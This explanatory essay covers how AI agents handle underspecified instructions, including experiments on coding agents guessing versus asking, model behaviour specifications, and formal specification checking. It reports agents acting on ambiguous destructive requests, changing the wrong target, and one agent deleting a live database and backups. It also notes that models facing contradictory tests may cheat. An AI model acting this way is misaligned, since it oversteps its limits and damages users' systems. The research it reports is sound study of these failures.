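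Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied tasks where a wrong action can do lasting damage. They built 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old copies of code or restarting a service. Within each family, the environment and the right action stayed the same, and only the instruction changed. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how clearly they identified the target (four levels) and how much harm a mistake could do (two levels), giving 32 wordings per family and 2,208 in all. Five combinations of model and harness acted on these instructions without having to ask permission, and a program checked what each had changed.

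Depending on the combination, agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs. In 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, they changed the wrong thing or more than they should have. The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct. When it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were correct and 75.1% hit a wrong target. If several targets fit the words equally well, even an agent that understood the instruction perfectly could not have identified the right one, so a low success rate was almost inevitable once the agents chose to act.

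The possible damage hardly affected that choice. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's live database and backups. Their experiment used simplified copies of real systems and some fairly small models, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in practice.

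### When agents ask and when they guess

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's harness asked in 44.5%. Questions became more common as the target became less clear. As the intended action became vaguer, the rate for Haiku in that harness rose from 30% to 34% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target leaves an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a vague wish gives the agent nothing definite to ask about.

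The figures from Huang and colleagues fit this explanation. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and in 4.9% when the constraints were. An agent can't get far without a goal, but it can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing. "Choose the best candidate" looks like a complete instruction, and the pile contains a definite list of names. On this evidence, a model will probably name someone without asking how to weigh the criteria.

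Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when it had full information. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The second increase was small because agents asked questions in only 4.9% of those runs. With full information, they succeeded on those tasks about 65% of the time (0.049 × 0.65 ≈ 0.032).

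In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let models ask for information missing from their instructions. They made 285 underspecified tasks by deleting information from long tasks in three existing test sets. A second language model, which knew what was missing, played the user and answered only questions about the missing information. On one set, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when it had the full instructions. It solved 47% of the underspecified versions when it couldn't ask questions, and 78% when it could. The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept tasks that several models could solve in full, and every trial attempt had failed on half of the underspecified versions in that set.

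Models varied widely in how often they asked about missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials on one test set, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on another, which involved repairing code. Asking more often didn't always improve results. On the code repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of trials and gained nothing from it, but its 79% success rate without asking was already the highest of the models tested. Some missing information is easy to work out, and an agent that asks about it wastes the user's time.

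A sentence about the user can change how many questions a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The task and the missing information were the same in both conditions. With the busy user, the model asked 124 questions over 300 trials instead of 266, and achieved 56.0% of the intermediate goals instead of 64.9%.

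The two studies seem to disagree about whether vague information is worse than none. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly hard, because it led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing than when it was blurred. For goals, which can be blurred like the manager's instruction or missing entirely, whether anyone answers the agents' questions may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues estimate that if someone did, success with a missing goal (36.6%) would overtake success with a blurred one (31.6%), because agents ask more than twice as often when the goal is missing.

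Agents also became less consistent. With full information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 92.2% of task-harness combinations, and in all three attempts on 69.3%. With a blurred goal, these figures fell to 51.6% and 15.1%. Among the combinations where it succeeded at least once, the share where it succeeded every time therefore fell from about 75% to 29%. This could be because the agent interpreted the blurred goal differently in different attempts, although some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

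A model's success with clear instructions is a poor guide to how it will handle unclear ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but the two lowest average rates when something was unclear. The comparison is a little unfair to models that stop to ask a question, because the task stays unfinished if the question goes unanswered.

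### A language model as the recruiter

An office can test some of a model's hiring decisions without knowing who the best candidate is, by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the model still picks the same person. It could reverse the order of the applications, replace "best candidate" with "strongest applicant", or give an applicant a different surname. If the answer changes, the model isn't interpreting the instruction the same way every time.

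The effect of order can be larger than it looks. Suppose a model compares applicants in pairs, decides a share *d* of the pairs on merit, and otherwise names whoever comes first. If the stronger applicant is equally likely to be in either position, the first applicant wins this share of the pairs:

*d*/2 + (1 − *d*) = 1 − *d*/2.

If the first applicant wins 60% of the time, *d* is 0.8, so the order determines the winner in one pair in five. The office can confirm this by running every pair in both orders and counting how often the chosen name changes.

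An office might not mind that order decides some pairs, since those could be close ones in which either applicant would do. The applicants have more reason to object, because if the office lists them alphabetically, the same people lose every close comparison.

Writing style can also affect a model's choice. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even after allowing for quality. A manager who asks for the best candidate does not mean the one who used the same model as the office. Reversing the order of the résumés would not by itself reveal this bias, because the model would favour the same résumé in either position.

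A model can also pass these tests by consistently acting on a reading that nobody in the office chose. One that always named the applicant with the most years of experience would pass all of them, even though experience predicts performance barely better than chance. The tester also has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the answer, and that decision already specifies part of the task. "The strongest applicant" may mean the same as "the best candidate", but "the best colleague" probably doesn't, so a different name may be the right response.

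### What developers write down

The model's answer depends on both the manager's sentence and its developers' decisions about how it should treat requests in general. *How to specify an alignment target* divides the developers' work into three steps: having a high-level idea (such as "helpful and harmless"), writing a detailed specification of it, and turning that specification into material a model can train on. Anthropic's early research on a helpful and harmless assistant skipped the second step. Paid workers rated the model's replies, and their ratings in effect defined "helpful" and "harmless". OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents that serve as detailed specifications.

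In OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, the company's high-level goals are not direct instructions to the model, as OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The model instead follows a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the result as a rule-based system with five levels of authority.

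A clause in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) addresses the problem that the experiments studied, in which an assistant misunderstands its task. For example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should follow the chain of command, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

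The clause combines a rule (the chain of command), an example (the deleted files) and an appeal to judgement ("as appropriate"). The example is equivalent to one row of a table marked "unacceptable", and "as appropriate" leaves the remaining cases to the model. Together they rule out emptying the desktop, but they don't settle whether the assistant should sort the files into folders, delete only the duplicates or ask first. Models in the LHAW experiments asked in from 0% to 97% of trials, and a reader couldn't work out from this clause which rate was appropriate.

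OpenAI keeps revising the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, clarified how a model should treat requests based on a false premise, and removed outdated guidance for earlier models. People extend the document when they come across cases it doesn't cover, so in Spizzirri's terms it isn't a closed specification.

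*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement and sound values that it can apply in context. Anthropic generally prefers judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it grants that rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to spot. It also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule could affect its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. The emergent misalignment experiments make this worry reasonable, because narrow training had broad effects in them too.

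Anthropic still sets some fixed rules, but only for especially high-stakes behaviour. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), calls them "hard constraints". OpenAI's clause depends on judgement, so both companies combine fixed rules with judgement, in different proportions.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. In the terms used earlier, each document is a written account of the ideal specification, the training material built from it is closer to the design specification, and the model's behaviour is the revealed specification. Anthropic states that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that the two might not always match. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. A person or another model has to judge whether each reply complies. This is fairly easy when the rule is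 an outright ban, but much harder when the instruction is to ask "as appropriate", because the grader then has to make the same judgement as the model.

Ji and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence on consistency. On the same tasks, one small OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in another. In the second harness, it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. If so, whether a model asks "as appropriate" depends partly on the harness software, which neither the user's instruction nor the behaviour document mentions.

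### Relying on judgement or writing it down

Relying on a model's judgement makes the most sense when nobody could have listed the situations in advance. A manager who tried to write down everything a hiring assistant must not do would leave something out, as did the designers who rewarded the height of a Lego block. A model with good judgement can also fill in obvious gaps, as agents did in Pu and colleagues' tasks when the missing detail was easy to infer. If it couldn't, the manager would have to explain that the output should be a person's name and not the name of the file.

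People can inspect written rules before anything goes wrong. A manager can read "never open the medical records" and know what it forbids. To learn what a model's judgement will forbid, the manager has to run the model on many cases and hope the next one is similar. Relying on judgement also makes it harder to tell what caused an error. If a model names Ada and the manager would have preferred Ben, the model may have misread the instruction, or read it correctly and weighed the applicants differently.

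The experiments suggest writing down the constraints first. Users often don't notice a missing constraint, because the agent finishes the work and it looks fine, whereas they usually notice a missing goal because the work stalls or the agent asks. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to begin with what the agent may do and which data it may use. Ji and colleagues add that naming the exact target is the precaution that takes the least effort, and that a person should stay involved when an action affects shared systems.

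Asking for permission at every step isn't a full solution. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but users who approve nearly every request may not read closely enough to catch a harmful one.

Another approach is for the model to state how it interprets an instruction before acting on it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "Write a TODO app" without specifying the programming language, platform or features. The assistant replies that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML for adding and deleting items, and the user can correct this plan before the assistant writes any code. The task still needs a specification, but the model makes it easier to write.

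The hiring model could likewise output the rule it will use, such as comparing applicants on skill and teamwork, with skill counting for 55%. A manager who has never thought about weights may find it easier to react to this rule than to invent a number. The manager may also accept the 55% only because the model proposed it, in which case the model has chosen the weight. The model may also output one rule and apply another, so somebody should check whether the stated rule selects the applicant it names. If the files contain scores, a clerk can do this with a calculator. Under the 55% rule, Cho comes first with 77.3, followed by Ben with 76.75 and Ada with 76.5.

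## Turning an instruction into something that can be checked

Once a hiring model has output its rule, a clerk can check its choice against that rule. Software researchers want something similar for requests to write code. Lahiri calls this intent formalization, which means translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The simplest specification is a test, which gives the right output for one input. An assertion is a condition that the program checks every time it runs, and a logical contract is one that a verifier can prove for every possible input. The fullest specifications are written in languages built for one kind of task, and software can generate the program from them. Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests where people are likely to misread the request, and adding fuller specifications only where reliability matters.

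### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

The two readings of "remove duplicates" turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, show a postcondition that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for each reading:

- the output contains as many different numbers as the input;
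- every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.

A programmer who wants 1, 3, 4 can see that the second specification is the right one to keep. But both are weak, because a program that returns the input unchanged meets the first, and a program that returns an empty list meets the second. Choosing between them shows which reading the programmer meant, but many wrong programs would still meet the chosen specification.

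Lahiri measures this weakness with tests, which people can do before anyone writes the program. Let *T* be a set of tests (*i*, *o*), each pairing an input with a right output. A specification *S* is sound for *T* if it accepts every pair in *T*. Its completeness for *T* is the share of wrong pairs (*i*, *o*′) it rejects, where each *o*′ is an altered version of a right output. An unsound specification is too strong, and an incomplete one is too weak. (Some researchers, including Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, use the two words the other way round.)

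The table applies these definitions to one test and four altered outputs. Each column adds a condition to the one before it. Lahiri's specification includes the first two conditions.

| Output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | Every number in the output occurs once in the input | And every such number is in the output | And the output repeats nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
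| 1, 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The score depends on which altered outputs the tester thinks of. All three specifications accept 4, 3, 1, which is a fault only if the user cares about order, and the request doesn't mention order.

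Even experts miss weak specifications. GPT-4 wrote one for finding the elements that two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required only that every element of the output be in both lists and that no element appear twice. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right output is [2, 3], but [2] and the empty list also pass. Requiring that an element be in the output exactly when it is in both lists fixes this. Lahiri reports that automatic scoring exposed the flaw, and that across the collection it found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

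### Asking about one output at a time

Few users want to read postconditions. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks users about single outputs instead. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks the user whether that test is right. It then discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer, and can repeat the process. If every test split the programs in half, three answers would reduce eight programs to one.

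In Lahiri's example, a user requests a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder eliminates the programs that keep repeats. The user doesn't have to think of specifying how to handle repeats in advance.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested this on 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant each time, and had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. With no questions beforehand, they evaluated the code correctly 40% of the time. When TiCoder first asked them to judge two tests, this rose to 84%. In a third version, the programmers supplied the output of each test themselves and then evaluated the code correctly 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%.

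One task shows why supplying outputs is harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

The study had only 15 participants, nine of them from academia, although Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. More importantly, the researchers told the participants what each program should do, so the experiment shows only that questions help people apply an intention they have already settled. If TiCoder asked a manager whether Cho should beat Ada, the manager might not have decided.

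### Catching real bugs

Endres and colleagues also tested whether generated postconditions could find bugs in real software. They used 525 historical bugs from large Java projects, for which both the faulty and repaired code exist. Two language models wrote postconditions, mostly from the programmers' comments. A postcondition caught a bug if the repaired code satisfied it and the faulty code didn't. In one project, a comment gave the maximum number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned this into an assertion, which the faulty code violated by producing longer lines.

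Across both models and two kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47. A programmer looking for an unknown bug also has no repaired version to compare with. Even with its better prompt, GPT-4 had only a 39% chance of writing a postcondition that ran and accepted the repaired code, so the programmer would have to pick the useful ones out of a larger number of bad ones.

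Endres and colleagues also classified postconditions for a separate set of short problems. Almost half included a check on the type of the output, such as whether it was a whole number. These checks were the easiest to write but the least useful, catching 14% of the faulty programs that language models had naturally produced. Conditions that required part of the output to have an exact value caught 82%, but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions.

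### Only the user can say

Lahiri's central difficulty is that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A programmer can test a program against a specification, but can check the specification only against what the user has in mind. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), he writes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user intends.

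Researchers have tried having a model write many specifications and keeping the most common one, but models repeat their mistakes. When Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications for one task, the largest group of equivalent specifications had eight members, all wrong, and only five specifications were correct. They instead have the model write the specification in two formal languages, designed so that the model can't reuse the same structure in both, and accept the result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

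*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) translates the specification back into English. The model that translates it never sees the user's request, so it can't copy it, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation showed that the specification described removing the last one. The average of the method's accuracy on faithful specifications and its accuracy on unfaithful ones was 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw the request and the specification together.

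Both methods compare a specification with the words of the request, so neither can determine which reading of "remove duplicates" a particular user has in mind, but they can reveal that there is more than one. Dai and colleagues found a case where the two formal versions disagreed because the task description was ambiguous. A disagreement like that is a good reason to ask the user.

The user may not be a good judge either. A 2026 study states its finding in its title, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. People who don't program can't easily read formal specifications, so *FlowCheck* (2026) uses a simpler language that describes only the actions, elements and flows of information a user can observe in a web application. More people can tell whether a specification in this language is right, though the language can express less.

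### What SpecGuard could formalize

A request and its tests can contradict each other, and a model that has to satisfy both may cheat. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) tried to prove such contradictions before a coding agent starts work. They took 349 tasks based on real bug reports and altered a test in each to contradict the report. In one task, the year 1 should appear as "0001" according to the report, but as "001" according to the altered test. One agent writes a formal specification from the report and the existing code, without seeing the tests. A second agent formalizes the tests, and a third connects the two. The proof checker Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both.

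With GPT-5.6 Sol as all three agents, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of tasks on average. It found a conflict without a full proof in another 5.9%, wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, and reached no conclusion in 34.9%.

In 51 of the tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that wasn't mentioned in the report. For example, one report was about stacking matrices side by side, but the altered test was about multiplying them. A specification faithful to that report can't determine the answer, so "inconclusive" is the right verdict. But SpecGuard still proved conflicts in 32.0% of its runs on these tasks. The agents presumably relied on the existing code or on general knowledge, which may be sensible but goes beyond formalizing the report.

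Other tasks were hard because of the information a specification would have to include. The table shows average results for each kind of information, excluding five tasks that depended on outside systems.

| What the specification has to represent | Tasks | Conflict proved | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Only the stated inputs | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
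| The behaviour of surrounding software | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Particular data stored with the project | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A long calculation | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

Long calculations mostly left the agents without a verdict, whereas missing data often led them to a wrong one. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the step that connects the specification with the tests, and none to Lean. They also inspected 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful. In one of the others, the connecting step returned "false" whatever the test required, and Lean accepted a proof that had nothing to do with the test.

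The problem is much smaller when the description is complete. On 187 self-contained programming problems, 180 of the generated specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones.

The matrix report and "remove duplicates" need different fixes. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), Dang, Tan and colleagues call a case with no rule a gap and a case with several permitted readings a fork. Filling a gap requires a new rule, while removing a fork requires narrowing an existing one. They found both in the standards for 5G mobile networks, which specialists write and revise for years. In 60 of the cases they found, two independent programs that follow the standards reacted differently. In one of these, the same message closed a single session in one program and disconnected the device entirely in the other.

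### Specifying by measures

Some requests, like the earlier one to click on traffic lights, are clear to everyone but hard to formalize. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example "Return only images that contain stop signs", which has no actionable specification, meaning one that picks out all and only the right images. He proposes to accept what people do as correct, provided they try to avoid bias, and to specify how closely the system must match them. His specification consists of performance measures, thresholds for those measures, and the facts about the system's use that determine which thresholds make sense.

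Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. A system returns 400 images, and 190 of these really do contain one. Berry uses three measures:

- Recall, the share of the right images that the system returns, is 190/200 = 95%.
- Precision, the share of the returned images that are right, is 190/400 = 47.5%.
- Summarization, the share of the images that the system removes, is 1 − 400/1,000 = 60%.

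Recall is not enough on its own, because a system that returned all 1,000 images would have a recall of 100%.

Berry considers two uses for such a system, and its low precision is dangerous only in the second. The first is collecting pictures to train another system. People can go through the 400 images and throw out the 210 that have no sign, which is much less work than searching all 1,000. The second is recognising signs from inside a self-driving car. Nobody has time to check the output before the car brakes, so each false detection may cause a sudden stop and a collision from behind.

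Berry suggests setting the thresholds at the recall and precision that people achieve on the same task. He guesses that both are about 99% for stop signs, and says that someone should test this. If he is right, a recall of 95% is too low for either use by his standard. It would suit the first use only if people searching through 1,000 images miss more than one sign in 20, which is possible because the work is tedious.

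Precision also depends on how common stop signs are. The system wrongly returned 210 of the 800 images without a sign, or about 26%. If only one image in 100 contained a sign, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3.5%. The system can therefore meet a precision threshold on one collection of images and fail it badly on another, so whoever writes the specification has to state which images the threshold applies to.

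In Berry's use of the formula *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, *R* is the request with "as well as a human would" added, and *S* is the measures and thresholds. This *S* applies to a system's whole record, not to single inputs and outputs, so 95% recall doesn't show which signs the system misses. The missed signs could be scattered at random or all be partly hidden by trees.

Rahimi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, address this problem for the word "pedestrian". They propose building a widely accepted benchmark for the concept and using it to find gaps in the training data and the trained model. Berry reports that one of their specifications requires a detector to recognise pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair, and objects that this is no more actionable than the original word. He is right that it doesn't define a pedestrian in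 terms of pixels, but it does identify groups for which performance can be measured separately. If 2% of the pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs, a detector can have 98% recall overall and zero recall for wheelchair users.

Someone still has to think of including wheelchairs in the list of requirements. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses a system's failures to prompt engineers to consider alternative requirements, which can extend the list after something has gone wrong.

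### Checks for a hiring machine

An office can write and check several conditions without defining the best candidate.

| Condition | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output is one name from the pile | Compare it with the list | Every applicant passes |
| The person is eligible, for example by holding a required licence | Look the person up in the register | Every eligible applicant passes |
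| The machine doesn't use a barred attribute, such as sex | Change the attribute in the files and run the machine again | Other details may reveal the attribute |
| The order of the files makes no difference | Shuffle the pile and run the machine again | The machine may apply a bad rule consistently |
| No other applicant scores higher on every quality | Compare the scores | Many applicants may pass |

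The third check is the least reliable. Amazon's résumé tool marked down résumés containing the phrase "women's chess club captain", and a tester who changed only an applicant's stated sex would have missed this. A better test would change every clue to the applicant's sex, but the tester has to know what the clues are.

Shuffling the files gives a firmer result, although nobody can try every order, since ten files can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. If 5% of the possible orders change the machine's answer, 60 random shuffles have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

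The office can also look for contradictions between its rules and its examples, as SpecGuard does. If the rules require a licence but somebody has marked an unlicensed applicant's old file "interview", no machine can satisfy both. The office can find this out before it uses any machine.

Even together, these checks are still very incomplete in Lahiri's sense. Suppose 40 of 50 applicants are eligible and one of the 40 is the right choice. The eligibility check rejects only 10 of the 49 wrong choices. The other checks help little against a bad rule applied consistently, such as always naming the eligible applicant with the most experience.

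Using Berry's method with his stop-sign figures, a machine would reduce 1,000 job applications to 400 and keep 190 of the 200 suitable people. That could be a reasonable first sift if managers then read the 400 files, but it would be a poor way to fill the job directly, because more than half of the 400 applicants would be unsuitable.

But the office can't calculate these figures without knowing which 200 people are suitable. It never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so it would have to treat managers' judgements as the right answers. Managers often disagree about applicants, though people agree about nearly all stop signs. A machine that matched the human standard might agree with one manager about as often as another manager does, and it could share any bias the managers have in common. The checks and measures also don't specify how to weigh skill against teamwork.

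### Assurance and false confidence

A partial specification gives assurance about what it covers. If the machine names somebody without the required licence, the office knows the output is wrong without needing a theory of the best candidate. But people may take a pass to mean more than it does, as with the verified sorting program that always returned an empty list. In one part of Amster and colleagues' collection, all 182 faulty specifications come with programs that a verifier has proved correct.

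*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much specifications help Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software faults. Without a specification, 85.0% of the model's repairs passed the hidden tests. When it also had to write a formal specification and prove that its code met it, the pass rate was between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification software. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the pass rate rose to 95.1% on average. Less than half of that gain came from the specification revealing which functions needed changing.

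Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote from the fault reports passed an audit. The most common defect, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only some of the behaviour the report called for. This may explain why writing a specification didn't help. A model that overlooks part of a task when it writes the code is likely to overlook the same part when it writes the specification, and the proof then succeeds despite the omission.

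Tests can give false confidence in the same way. Ma and colleagues took the repairs that had passed every hidden test and had other models search for inputs on which these repairs and the official ones behaved differently. The models found such inputs for almost a third of the passing repairs.

A check is more useful when it comes from a different source than the work it checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written program for FrodoKEM, an encryption method with several security settings. The program put two bits of the message in each number it produced, which is right only for the smallest setting. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded, but published test cases for the larger settings exposed the error. An office that lets a hiring model write its own checks runs a similar risk. It could have someone who has never used the model write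 some of them.

It also helps if a checking system can return "inconclusive". Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered tasks and judged them by a majority of five votes. That method never returned "inconclusive", and it wrongly cleared 39.8% of the tasks, compared with SpecGuard's 8.1%. Treating SpecGuard's inconclusive verdicts as warnings would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but it would also hold up about 24% of the sound ones. For a hiring machine, the same precaution would send every pile back to the manager, because the check on whether the named person is the best candidate would always be inconclusive.
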